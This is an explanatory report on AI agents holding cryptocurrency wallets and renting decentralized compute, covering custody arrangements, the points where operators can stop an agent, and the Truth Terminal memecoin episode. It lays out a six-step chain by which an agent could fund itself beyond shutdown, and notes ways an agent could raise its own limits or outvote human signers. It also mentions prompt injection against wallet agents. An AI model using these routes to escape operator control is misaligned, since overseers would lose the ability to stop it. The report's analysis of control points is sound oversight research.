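# Cryptocurrency, decentralized compute markets and AI-controlled wallets outside operator control

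## What permissionless money and computing power are

A cryptocurrency is digital money that users send to one another without a bank in between. A network of independently run computers keeps the record of who owns what. The network is "permissionless", meaning that anyone who follows its technical rules can join, hold coins and make payments without a company or state first approving an account. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, was the first currency of this kind. Ethereum, which came later, can also run programs.

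Some of the users are now AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as sending payments or running code. Its operator is the person or organisation that launches it. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes the typical autonomous agent as controlling its own wallet, from which it can swap, lend or pay without a person approving each transaction, although most deployments have spending limits and a list of permitted actions. Most of this activity is on Ethereum and the networks built on top of it. Computing power also has permissionless markets, where many separate owners rent out their machines. An agent with a wallet and access to these markets might be able to keep running after its operator tries to stop it. How far that is possible depends on what this money is, what the computers do, and at which points someone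 can refuse to deal with the agent.

### The ledger and the keys

A cryptocurrency's transactions are recorded on a blockchain. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, defines a blockchain as a distributed ledger of cryptographically signed transactions grouped into blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous block, a short digest that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. Altering an old entry therefore breaks the match with every later block, and comparison with other copies of the ledger reveals the change.

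Ownership depends on a pair of numbers, called keys, that the user's own software generates. The private key is kept secret and signs transactions. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature but cannot feasibly derive the private key from it. Hashing the public key gives the address, a short string that works like an account number. Users can create as many addresses as they want, with no name attached to any of them.

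Whoever has the private key can spend the coins at its address, and the network accepts no other proof of ownership. If the owner loses the key, the coins are lost too. A thief who copies the key can spend them. The software that stores keys is called a wallet, although the coins themselves exist only as entries on the ledger. The user holds the key in a self-custodial wallet, while in a custodial wallet a company holds it and can refuse or freeze payments, as a bank can.

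### One payment, from signature to settlement

The Ethereum project's developer page *Transactions* gives the example of Bob sending Alice 1 ether, Ethereum's own coin. Bob's wallet writes a short message containing the two addresses, the amount, a serial number and the highest fee he will pay, then signs it with his private key. At this step, only the holder of the key can stop the payment. The holder is Bob or, if he uses a custodial wallet, the company that runs it.

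The signed message goes to a node, one of the computers that make up the network. According to Cyfrin's *The lifecycle of a transaction*, the node verifies the signature, confirms that Bob has enough ether for the payment and the maximum fee, puts the message in a waiting area and passes it on to its peers. These checks don't establish whether a person or a program signed the message, although the developer page describes the sending account as one that a human manages. A node's owner could discard Bob's message, but the other nodes would not have to do the same.

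Next, somebody has to put the payment into a block. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum selects one validator, a participant who has locked up ether as a stake, to propose the next block. The chance of being selected is proportional to the size of the stake. The validator can leave Bob's payment out, but a different validator may include it 12 seconds later. Keeping the payment out for longer takes coordination. Yaga and colleagues write that a large enough group of colluding block publishers could ignore the transactions of particular users or whole countries.

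Bob pays for the computation, and the price does not depend on the sum he sends. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computing work. At a base fee of 190 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and a tip of 10 gwei, the fee is

(190 + 10) × 21,000 = 4,200,000 gwei = 0.0042 ether.

Bob's balance falls by 1.0042 ether and Alice's rises by 1. The difference is the 0.0042 ether fee, of which the network destroys 0.00399 and the validator keeps 0.00021. As more validators endorse the chain, the block becomes "finalized". Changing it would then take an attack costing many billions of dollars, according to the developer page's estimate.

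Bitcoin's block publishers, the miners, instead compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the network accepts the chain with the most work behind it. To reverse a payment, an attacker must secretly build a longer chain that leaves the payment out. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008), the pseudonymous paper that proposed the system, gives the odds of success. If honest miners find the next block with probability p and the attacker with probability q, the chance that the attacker ever makes up a deficit of z blocks is (q/p)^z when p is larger than q, and 1 otherwise. Allowing also for blocks the attacker prepares while the recipient waits, an attacker with 10% of the computing power succeeds after six blocks about once in 4,000 attempts. If the attacker has 30%, the recipient must wait 24 blocks before the risk drops below one in a thousand. The recipient's safety is therefore probabilistic and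 depends on nobody controlling a majority of the computing power.

Even a settled payment can sometimes be reversed. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and took about $50 million. Holders of ether voted for a "hard fork", a change of rules incompatible with the old software, which returned the money. Those who rejected the change kept using the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites the episode to show how hard it is to halt even one program, since the community had to split the entire network to do it.

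Alice cannot refuse the coins. But if Bob is buying something from her, she can withhold it, which matters for an agent that needs goods or services.

### What a bank can do

A bank payment passes through institutions that know both customers and hold their accounts. Marino and Juels (2025) call this a chokepoint in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. The bank, or the government that supervises it, can monitor a payment, halt it, freeze the account and often reverse a transfer made in error. In the United States, "know your customer" (KYC) rules require financial firms to identify their customers, and the firms use this information to stop dealings with people the authorities consider dangerous.

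Bitcoin was designed to remove the middleman from electronic payments. Nakamoto argued that banks cannot avoid mediating disputes, so electronic payments are never completely final; mediation raises costs, and merchants who fear reversals ask customers for more information than they would otherwise need. Irreversible payments protect sellers, but a buyer who sends coins to the wrong address has nobody to appeal to.

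Marino and Juels argue that nobody can generally freeze an account or halt a transaction on a blockchain. Exchanges that swap coins for ordinary money, companies behind custodial wallets and issuers of certain tokens still have some control, though enforcement there is uneven. Even without registration, payments are not private, because the ledger is public. An investigator who obtains an exchange's customer records may be able to link a name to an address and then read its past transactions.

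Yaga and colleagues describe blockchains as "tamper evident and tamper resistant" rather than immutable, a popular description they reject as "not strictly true". Software developers, block publishers and users all have some say in how a blockchain runs, although it is often said that no one controls it. In 2013, a faulty release split Bitcoin into two competing chains, and its developers settled which would survive by reverting to the older version. The businesses around a network can also fail when the network does not. Wu recounts that an outage at Amazon's cloud in October 2025 took down the exchange Coinbase and several other platforms within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, describes many projects in the field as "decentralized in name only". Whether a given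 service is permissionless in practice has to be established case by case.

### Smart contracts and the coins they create

Ethereum's ledger can hold programs as well as balances. A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds and moves coins by fixed rules. It has its own address and runs when a transaction calls it. Every node that executes it must reach the same result, so a contract cannot look up a web page or a share price, and an outside service called an oracle must supply such data. The caller pays for execution in gas, and the program stops if the gas runs out.

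Once a smart contract is on the ledger, it generally stays there, and its author cannot withdraw it. But the author can write a stop function into the code beforehand, so whether anybody can switch a contract off depends on its code.

Most tokens are simple smart contracts that keep a table of addresses and balances and have a function to move an amount from one address to another. Here "token" always means a coin, not the word fragments that language models process. Ether is the network's own coin and needs no contract. Sending a token usually still requires a little ether for the fee, so an agent that holds a lot of some obscure token but no ether may be unable to move it.

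Stablecoins are one of two kinds of token that recur in the history of AI agents. A stablecoin is meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, and usually has a company behind it. Marino and Juels note that stablecoin contracts let issuers block addresses and freeze or confiscate funds. An issuer with these controls can stop payments in its coin even when the network is permissionless. Agents still use stablecoins because they need predictable prices, Wu explains. He cites an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, put open-ended money decisions to 36 language models across 9,000 scenarios. Of the responses, 53% favoured stablecoins for payments and 79% favoured Bitcoin for long-term saving. The choices were hypothetical and the institute has an interest in the results, but the preference for stablecoins in payments fits what agents do in practice.

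A memecoin has no product or income behind it, and its price depends on attention. The price can rise a thousandfold because of a joke and fall as quickly. Memecoins largely made up the best-known fortune associated with an AI, that of the online persona Truth Terminal in 2024.

### Weights, GPUs and rented machines

Money keeps an agent running only if it buys computation. An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running text through the model, measuring how far off its predictions are, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over an enormous body of text. Inference means running the trained model. The weights stay fixed while the computer combines them with the user's input to produce an answer, one fragment of a word at a time. An agent needs inference every time it decides what to do next, but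 it needs training only to improve or replace its own model.

Both jobs consist largely of huge numbers of multiplications. As a rule of thumb, a model that uses all its weights at every step performs two arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of text it writes, or 140 billion operations for a model with 70 billion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of training text. An ordinary processor is poorly suited to this work because it does relatively few calculations at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed for drawing images, does thousands at once.

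Memory is the other constraint. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes to store them. The standard version of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two of these chips unless its weights are compressed, which usually reduces quality somewhat. Bitcoin's large stock of mining hardware doesn't help because, as Wu points out, its specialised chips cannot run AI.

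Access to a model's weights matters as much as access to chips. Several leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell only inference, through accounts they can close. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware, so its developer can't cut off a user by closing an account.

Most customers rent that hardware from a cloud company. The largest, called hyperscalers, own enormous data centres, know who is paying and can shut a machine down. A decentralized compute market instead uses a blockchain to match customers with many independent owners of processors and to handle payment. Customers pay in tokens, and a customer refused by one owner can still try others.

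### The switches, and the chain an agent would have to complete

An operator can normally stop an agent in three ways: close the account it uses to reach a model or another service, cut off its money, or turn off the server it runs on. If the operator is unwilling or has vanished, the companies that provide the account, the payments and the server can often do the same. Permissionless services may remove some of these options, because an operator cannot withdraw an agent's money if only the agent holds the private key, and there is no single server to turn off if the agent rents computing power from a changing set of strangers.

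Giving an agent a wallet does not by itself free it from its operator's control. In the usual arrangement, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, the person behind the agent holds the owner keys, sets the objective and collects the profit. Some developers want agents to have more independence. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that have wallets and identities independent of any human operator and participate as equals in a global market. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses its title as the term for the end point, a persistent AI system that acquires the resources for its own operation and needs no continuing human participation. Such an agent pays for itself once its expected revenue covers the cost of inference, storage and outside software services. It can then buy new machines to run on and treat each one as disposable.

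To get there, an agent would have to complete a chain of six steps:

1. Hold the private keys to its funds, in such a way that its operator cannot use them or take them back.
2. Get money, whether by work, trading, gifts or the sale of a token.
3. Turn that money into something its suppliers accept, which may mean finding buyers for a thinly traded coin or passing an exchange's identity check.
4. Rent computing power from someone who will take its payment.
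5. Run a model on the rented machines that is capable enough to manage all the other steps.
6. Cover its costs, month after month, out of what it earns.

A person may supply any of these links. An agent whose admirers pay its bills still depends on them and remains subject to some control, even if its original operator can no longer stop it. Each link has its own evidence and its own points where someone can refuse to cooperate. The report examines the keys first.

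## Who controls an AI agent's wallet

When developers say that an agent "has" a wallet, they often mean only that it can request payments from one. The key may be in the agent's own software, on a device the operator carries or on a company's servers. Several people may share control of one account. The arrangement determines who can stop a payment and what happens to the agent if its operator disappears.

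### From proposal to settled payment

Suppose an agent is about to spend five dollars in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on market data. The model first produces text naming the payee and the amount. The operator can then change the agent's instructions or replace the model, and a company that supplies the model can close the account. Outsiders may also have some influence. *SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents that buy and sell, warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text leads an agent to reveal or misuse its wallet credentials. Traditional key management relies on a human user to recognise and resist such tricks.

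Ordinary software then turns the model's text into a transaction with an address, an amount and a network. Whoever maintains this software can alter or block the payment, and a bug can send the money to the wrong place. According to *SoK*, a key challenge for agents that handle money is checking that the transaction carries out the model's instructions.

Next, the transaction needs a signature. The *Security* page of Coinbase's developer documentation describes how the company's hosted wallets provide one. The service authenticates the credential sent with the request, then forwards the request to an enclave, a sealed computing environment with no permanent storage and a single data connection. The enclave verifies the authorisation, decrypts the private key, signs the transaction and returns the result. Coinbase also checks every transfer against the US sanctions list and blocks payments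 to listed addresses before they reach the network. Developers can add their own rules through Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, which accepts or rejects signing requests based on destination, value and network. They can also delete the credential and create another, which should stop an agent that has only the old one from making payments.

Once a signed transaction reaches the network, the operator has very little power over it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares a private key to a bearer asset because nobody can revoke it the way they could revoke a password. Pending transactions are also public, so traders can place their own orders around a large trade and profit at the sender's expense. Finalised payments are generally irreversible, so the operator's checks need to come before signing or, at the latest, before submission.

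Algithami reviewed 317 works on agents and blockchains and found five patterns of integration. Some agents only read the ledger, and some simulate transactions or draft them for a person. Others act under delegated permission, sign transactions on their own or work with other agents. Only some of these agents can spend money without a person's approval, although a developer might describe any of them as connected to a wallet.

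### Where the key can be

The most restrictive arrangement leaves the key with the operator. Ledger makes hardware wallets, small devices that store private keys and sign transactions. In July, The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) reported the launch of a set of agent tools that includes Ledger's Agent Intent. With this feature, the agent queues proposed payments, and the operator reads each one on the device's screen and physically confirms or rejects it. An attacker who takes over the agent can request a signature but cannot make the device sign.

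This protection works only if the operator reads the screen, which becomes tedious if the agent makes hundreds of payments a day. Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) therefore proposes that payments within a human-set policy go through automatically and a person decide the rest. Ledger sells the devices, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Alternatively, a company can host the key and apply limits. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, launched in February 2026, work this way and let the operator cap spending per session and per transaction. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* calls the product a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent", but the same page says the private keys are kept in Coinbase's infrastructure. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* says that even Coinbase can't access the keys, and that customers can export them for backup. If this is accurate, Coinbase can't simply take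 the coins, as "self-custody" implies, but it can refuse to process a payment, which the term doesn't convey.

Circle, the issuer of USDC, splits control differently. Its agent wallets use two key shares, one of them Circle's, and a signature requires both, so neither Circle nor the user can move the money alone. The agent never sees either share. An operator could, for example, set limits with Circle of 100 USDC per payment, 500 per day, 2,000 per week and 5,000 per month, or restrict payments to approved addresses. Changing these rules requires a code that Circle sends by email.

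The email account therefore matters as much as the key shares. Circle warns that an agent with access to the operator's inbox can log in by itself and perform every wallet operation. The code for changing a limit goes to the same address, so the agent could presumably raise its own limits.

Other designs grant permission for one task at a time. Cobo, which sells wallet services, offers task-level permissions that expire and that the owner can revoke. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly recommends giving agents delegated authority with spending caps, time limits and emergency revocation. It describes the standard private key as a poor fit for agents because the key gives its holder unlimited control.

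#### Several signatures

An account can also require several keys. In a k-of-n account, any k of the n signers can authorise a payment, so n − k + 1 of them must refuse to block it. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions*, a guide from a maker of such accounts, describes a 2-of-3 account shared by one agent and two people. The agent needs one person's approval to pay. Neither person has a veto, because the other can approve the payment. The two people can also spend without the agent.

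Safe recommends having more signers than the threshold requires, so the account stays usable if a key is lost. However, collecting approvals can take minutes or hours.

An account that requires several signatures can still be outside human control. Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* describes a 2-of-4 account with two agents and two people, in which one agent checks the other's proposals. The two agents can meet the threshold by themselves, so the people cannot block a payment that both agents approve. People can be sure of blocking the agents only if the threshold is higher than the number of agents, and even then one person's approval may be enough to let a payment through. A second agent may catch the first one's mistakes, but if both run on the same model, the same malicious text might deceive both.

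#### Rules in the account itself

One key controls an ordinary Ethereum account. A smart-contract account runs code that determines which signatures and payments to accept, a method developers call account abstraction. Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* uses this method to give an agent an allowance. The owners choose a token, an amount and an interval, such as 100 USDC every day. The agent signs payments with its own key, and the contract rejects any that would exceed the allowance. Spending the rest of the treasury requires the owners' signatures.

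A company's server can apply the same cap, but the company could change the rule or make an exception. A rule on the blockchain is easier to verify and harder to bypass. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* notes that such a rule may also be rigid, expensive and too public for institutions that want to keep their policies private. The paper recommends enforcing the hard limits as close to the wallet as possible.

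#### The agent holds the key

Finally, the agent's own process can hold the only key. Safe's *Basic setup to equip your AI agent with a Smart Account* explains how to do this but discourages it as less secure, though it notes that "many projects choose this setup for simplicity". Automaton, a program from Conway Research, generates a wallet on its first run and prompts for a name, initial instructions and its creator's address. The project's description calls it a "sovereign AI agent" with "no human operator required".

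Even when an AI agent's software signs transactions by itself, somebody else may have the key. The software needs access to the key to sign, and on an ordinary machine the administrator can usually copy whatever the software can read. Keys sealed in hardware are meant to prevent this.

| Arrangement | Who can sign | Who can veto a payment | Who can stop the signer | Who can rewrite the agent's instructions |
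|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each payment | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator; an outsider who influences the agent still needs the operator's approval |
| Company hosts the key under limits | Company's system, on an authorised request | Company; operator, through limits set beforehand | Company; operator, by withdrawing the agent's access | Operator; an outsider can misuse the agent up to the limits |
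| 2-of-3 account with one agent and two people | Any two signers | The two people together | The two people, by replacing the agent's key | Operator; an outsider still needs one person's approval |
| Smart-contract allowance | Agent, up to the allowance | Nobody within the allowance; the contract rejects anything above it | Owners, by cancelling the allowance | Operator; an outsider can misuse the agent up to the allowance |
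| Agent's process holds the only key | Agent, and anyone who copies the key | Nobody, unless the software has its own checks | Whoever controls the machine | Whoever controls the software; an outsider who influences the agent may reach all the money |

Custody limits the damage from bad instructions but has little effect on who can give them, which depends on who runs the agent's software and whose text the model reads. Ledger's essay points out that one person may own an agent while another controls it, in which case a record that names only the owner would lead people to blame the wrong person.

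### Automation and autonomy

*Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), the announcement of Coinbase's product, describes agents that buy their own computing power and storage, "creating truly self-sustaining machine economies". Allen and colleagues say it is a common misconception in the field that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They argue that this belief confuses two kinds of autonomy.

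Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A smart contract that releases money on a certain date has no intelligence autonomy, because it only follows a fixed rule, but it may have a lot of execution autonomy. A typical AI agent can plan and make decisions over many steps, but it has little execution autonomy because an administrator can turn off its server at any moment.

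According to Allen and colleagues, a wallet lets an AI agent trade and pay without waiting for a person to approve each transaction. Agents don't need a blockchain for this, because software can also make payments through conventional financial services. A wallet does not improve the model's decisions or make the server it runs on harder to turn off.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu takes the opposite view and calls blockchains the basis for "genuine agent autonomy". Xu accepts that today's agents depend on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. But an agent can join a blockchain without an identity document, and a smart contract can hold a customer's payment until the agent delivers its work, so neither side has to rely on a court. Xu concludes that agents would no longer need people to open accounts, sign contracts or process payments.

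This argument is about independence from banks and courts, and it doesn't address who controls the server. Xu's design includes a separate layer of decentralized hardware because an agent cannot run without computing power. The two papers' positions are therefore closer than their language suggests. Both imply that an agent with a wallet still depends on the server's owner if it runs on a conventional server.

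Allen and colleagues also concede that blockchain payments can be more resistant to censorship than centralized ones, and that the network can treat an agent's transactions the same way as a person's. Reliability varies by chain, however. Bitcoin has had no major outage for more than a decade, while some other chains have had repeated ones. The concession covers only settlement, the last step of the payment, and not the companies that host keys or issue stablecoins.

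The same survey lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a possible danger of combining AI with cryptocurrency. This is consistent with its criticism of wallets, because such an agent would need computing power and a model outside anyone's control as well as a wallet.

### When the operator is gone

The argument that operators can shut down their agents depends on the operator being present and willing to act. An operator who has lost interest could still shut the agent down but may never do so. If the operator dies without leaving any passwords, perhaps only the companies that supply the server and the model can stop the agent.

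Abandoned software often stops without anyone deciding that it should, because a bank card expires, a bill goes unpaid and the hosting company turns off the machine. An agent that can pay the bill removes this safeguard for as long as its money lasts and the host accepts its payments. Such an agent is still automated rather than autonomous, because the host can turn off the server, but someone now has to notice the agent and choose to act.

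How long the agent can keep paying depends on the custody arrangement. If the operator must confirm every payment on a device, spending stops at once and proposed payments queue up. A Circle login session lasts seven days, after which the agent needs a new emailed code, which it could get if it can read the inbox. Coinbase lets developers sign for an absent user only under a short-lived delegation that the user created beforehand. If the developer's own credential authorises payments, the developer could delete it, but if the developer has vanished, Coinbase would be best placed to refuse the payments.

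In the 2-of-3 account, one person can disappear without much effect because the other can still approve payments. If both disappear, the agent has only one of the two signatures it needs, and the coins can't be spent. In the 2-of-4 account with two agents, the agents can keep spending after both people are gone.

An allowance also continues if the owners who set it disappear, because only their signatures can cancel it. At 100 USDC a day, a treasury of 36,500 USDC would support an agent for a year, provided the agent also had coins for network fees. The daily limit slows spending but does not end the allowance. An operator who wants spending to stop if the owners disappear also needs an expiry date or a permission that somebody has to renew.

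If the agent alone holds the key, there is no approval that can expire and no spending limit. Conway Research describes a different stopping condition for Automaton: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The description also includes a note from the creator, who goes by Sigil, about buying more physical servers for Conway Cloud to provide "more homes for automatons". An agent on those servers might have no active operator, but the owner of the servers could still turn it off.

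Some developers plan for the loss of an operator by using more than one. Safe Foundation's *The new AI agent economy will run on smart accounts* describes services on the Olas network that consist of one or more agents, each with its own operator. The agents can share ownership of a Safe account. The foundation, which promotes these accounts, reports that such services produced over 4% of all Safe transactions on the Gnosis Chain blockchain. If one operator leaves, the others can keep the service running as long as enough agents remain to meet the account's signature threshold. Stopping the service would then require enough of the remaining operators to switch off their agents.

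## Truth Terminal and how an AI persona came to hold millions

The best-known AI with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. In October 2024 people began to call it the first AI millionaire, because strangers had sent large amounts of cryptocurrency to a wallet in its name. The coins were worth millions at market prices. But Andy Ayrey, the New Zealand artist and researcher who built the chatbot, managed the wallet and later shared control of it with other people. Of the custody arrangements described above, this most resembles those in which people approve each payment.

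### Two chatbots and a training error

In March 2024 Ayrey connected two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, and let them talk to each other without human input. He told Pirate Wires, an online magazine, in 2025 that he had steeped one copy in ideas about consciousness while the other simulated a computer. He published the transcripts on a website he named Infinite Backrooms. In about a third of the 9,000 conversations, the models drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, they invented a religion about Goatse, an obscene picture that early internet users posted to shock each other.

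Ayrey then tried to train a copy of himself on his conversations with Claude. By his account, he made a mistake in the code, so most of the training data came from occasions when he had said something that made Claude refuse. This produced a crude, attention-seeking character with a fixation on Goatse. According to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, a profile on a guide site for the Solana blockchain, TechCrunch reported that he had also trained it on his journal entries, his brainstorming sessions and a paper he had written about the invented religion. The fixation that later made the money therefore came from material Ayrey had chosen, even if he had not meant to use it in those proportions.

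Truth Terminal was built on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Ayrey could therefore retrain it and run it without an account at an AI company.

Truth Terminal began posting on X in June 2024 according to Solana Compass, or in July according to Pirate Wires. Its posts mixed dirty jokes and religious pronouncements with requests for money. *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an article from the Argentine news site MDZ, lists a budget to write a book, a laboratory in a forest and servers of its own among its requests.

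### The bitcoin grant

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the account's first few dozen followers. He chatted with the bot in public, and its replies listed hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey among its needs. He then offered it $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions. *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, a sceptical article from the cryptocurrency news site Protos, dates the payment to 9 July 2024.

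When Andreessen asked where to send the money, MDZ recounts, the model invented a Bitcoin address. A language model can write a string that looks like an address but for which nobody has the key. MDZ says the coins would have been lost for good, though wallet software might have rejected the address first, because Bitcoin addresses contain a check against typing errors. Ayrey created a real wallet, connected it to the bot's system and corrected the post. The first expense was $1,000, paid to Ayrey himself for access to an image-generation service.

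A Coinbase employee, Conor Grogan, also offered to help Truth Terminal generate a secure wallet, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Both he and Andreessen seem to have understood who would look after the money. Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving it to Ayrey, and that both men played up the story of a self-reliant AI as a joke. That fits how the payment was made, since Truth Terminal could not have supplied a working address without a person's help.

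The grant mattered more for the attention it brought than for the money. The Information describes Truth Terminal as a passion project with a few dozen followers until Andreessen's posts made it more widely known. Pirate Wires reports that it had 8,000 followers by the end of its first week. By March 2025 it had about 250,000.

### A coin made by a stranger

In the autumn of 2024 the bot began posting about "Goatseus Maximus", supposedly a new species of Goatse, and said it would keep posting about it until it existed. On 10 October an anonymous account replied to one of the posts with a link to a new memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The coin's creator had used pump.fun, a website on the Solana blockchain where anonymous users can create memecoins and offer them for trading.

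Truth Terminal's account soon endorsed the coin. The Information reports that the bot did so without prompting from Ayrey, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* describes an "apparently independent choice". According to Protos, Ayrey has conceded that the bot is only semi-autonomous and often depends on human discretion, and Solana Compass says that he approves its posts. These accounts are compatible, because a model can write an endorsement unprompted and a person can still decide whether to post it.

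Traders liked the joke, and many also liked the idea of a coin with an AI behind it. GOAT's market capitalisation (the latest price multiplied by the number of coins) passed $150 million by Monday 14 October and $225 million the next day, and was above $500 million ten days after the launch. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, a scholarly paper on how people talk to chatbots, quotes Ayrey describing the episode as "a study in memetic contagion". GOAT later reached $1.3 billion, then lost most of that value.

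Meanwhile, another X user had prompted Truth Terminal to set up a wallet on Solana. The account posted an address, and people began sending coins to it. Andreessen said he had no part in creating GOAT and owned none of it.

### Half a million, one million or 66 million

Daily Dot traced the story's sudden popularity to a post on X which claimed that an AI had "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million and was quickly becoming a millionaire. A stranger had made the coin, GOAT, and $150 million was the total value of everyone's holdings, but many readers took the post to mean that the AI had made the coin and was worth that much.

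The bot's wallet held only about 0.2% of GOAT's roughly one billion coins. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain analysis company Arkham, counted 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet and valued them at $635,000, or about 33 cents each. When all GOAT coins together were worth $150 million, the wallet's 1.93 million would have been worth about $290,000.

Most of the published figures are consistent once it is clear which day's price they use and which tokens they count. For example, *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) dates the bot's first $1 million to 20 October. A holding of 1.93 million GOAT would reach that value at 52 cents a token, which implies a market capitalisation of about $520 million. This matches The Information's figure for the coin's tenth day.

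| Date | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $50,000 | The bitcoin grant |
| Mid-October 2024 | More than $500,000 | All tokens in the public wallet, according to Blockworks |
| About 15 October 2024 | $656,000 | The same wallet, $635,000 of it in GOAT, according to Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | $1 million | The bot's supposed wealth, according to Lazar |
| After 20 October 2024 | About $1.5 million | GOAT only |
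| After other memecoins had risen | About $40 million | All tokens |
| Probably around January 2025 | $66 million | All tokens, according to MDZ |

If the number of coins had not changed, the $1.5 million figure implies a price of 78 cents per coin, which GOAT passed on its way to the peak and again on its way down. Even at GOAT's peak market value of $1.3 billion, 1.93 million coins would have been worth only $2.5 million, so most of a $40 million total must have been other tokens. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reported that another memecoin had overtaken GOAT.

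All these figures are the number of coins held multiplied by the latest price. Selling the whole holding could have brought in far less if the coins were thinly traded.

### Gifts from people who wanted something

GOAT's success gave people a reason to send the bot more coins. According to Pirate Wires, fans and scammers made thousands of memecoins in its honour and sent some of them to its wallet in the hope that the visibility would raise the price. A person who creates a coin can give away a large share of it at almost no cost. If the bot then mentions the coin, or traders notice it in the wallet, the coins the sender kept may become valuable.

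In one of the Infinite Backrooms conversations, Truth Terminal listed ideas for raising money and picked the name "Fartcoin" as its favourite. According to Solana Compass, citing Decrypt, unknown traders found the transcript and launched a coin with that name. Fartcoin's market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion in January 2025, almost twice GOAT's peak.

Other people badgered the bot to promote tokens. It once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce how much the bot dealt with cryptocurrency.

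On 29 October 2024 attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a fake "Infinite Backrooms" token. They made about $600,000 before its price collapsed, according to a report by The Block that Solana Compass cites. Ayrey later told Pirate Wires that the culprit was a man in Australia who had gambled the money away in online casinos. The attackers did not get into Truth Terminal's account or wallets, but Ayrey's team moved its funds to new wallets as a precaution.

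Moving the funds was a sensible response to a break-in, since someone who had got into one of Ayrey's accounts might also have got hold of his keys. It also required somebody to sign transactions for everything in the old wallets, which the people around the bot could do at short notice.

### How much of this the bot did

The model wrote the posts that gave GOAT its name, and without them the coin would probably not have existed. Its endorsement also helped draw traders to GOAT, which was one of many new memecoins. People did everything else. Ayrey built the bot and let it post, and Andreessen made it famous among investors. An anonymous user minted GOAT, traders pushed up the price, and fans and promoters sent tokens to the wallet.

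Marino and Juels call Truth Terminal the most famous example of an AI agent using cryptocurrency in the wild. It got rich from gifts, which it received because it was funny and people were watching, much as companies give celebrities free clothes in the hope that they'll be photographed wearing them. Marino and Juels say such agents are appealing because they can follow prices and other signals continuously and carry out financial strategies faster than people, but Truth Terminal had no trading strategy and didn't need to be fast.

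The episode shows that an AI persona can attract a lot of money without offering any product or service. As Blockworks put it, "Memecoins turn attention into money." Permissionless networks made this much easier because nobody had to approve the new coin or the gifts, and senders did not need to know who would control the coins they sent. Admirers could have contributed through an ordinary donation page, but it would have been useless to someone promoting a new memecoin.

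Arkham argues that GOAT's success "validates the thesis" that cryptocurrency can be a banking system for AI, because it avoids the identity checks that keep software from having bank accounts. This is right about receiving money, but Arkham also says that the bot relied on human intermediaries to create its wallet. Its evidence is a large balance, which is little evidence of whether software can spend money by itself.

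It is also unclear how often this could happen again. Part of Truth Terminal's appeal was its novelty as the first AI millionaire, which later chatbots can't repeat. Other agents with associated coins have had very mixed results. Lazar placed the episode somewhere between performance art, research and a "pump-and-dump investment strategy", a scheme in which promoters talk up an asset and then sell it to latecomers.

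### Who could spend the money

On 21 October 2024, the day after Lazar's date for the first million, Ayrey said publicly that he had received 1.25 million GOAT as gifts and had not traded any of them, according to IQ.wiki, a user-edited encyclopedia. These coins were separate from the 1.93 million in the bot's wallet. He also promised not to trade on his inside knowledge of the coin for personal gain, and said he planned to transfer the bot's wallets to legal entities such as trusts.

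The promise assumes a conflict of interest: Ayrey could influence what Truth Terminal posted, its posts could move the price of GOAT, and he held GOAT himself. An agent that ran its own account and wallet would not have created this conflict for its developer. Protos points out that, as the owner, Ayrey also had legal duties concerning the promotion of financial products, truthful advertising and dealings with people under sanctions.

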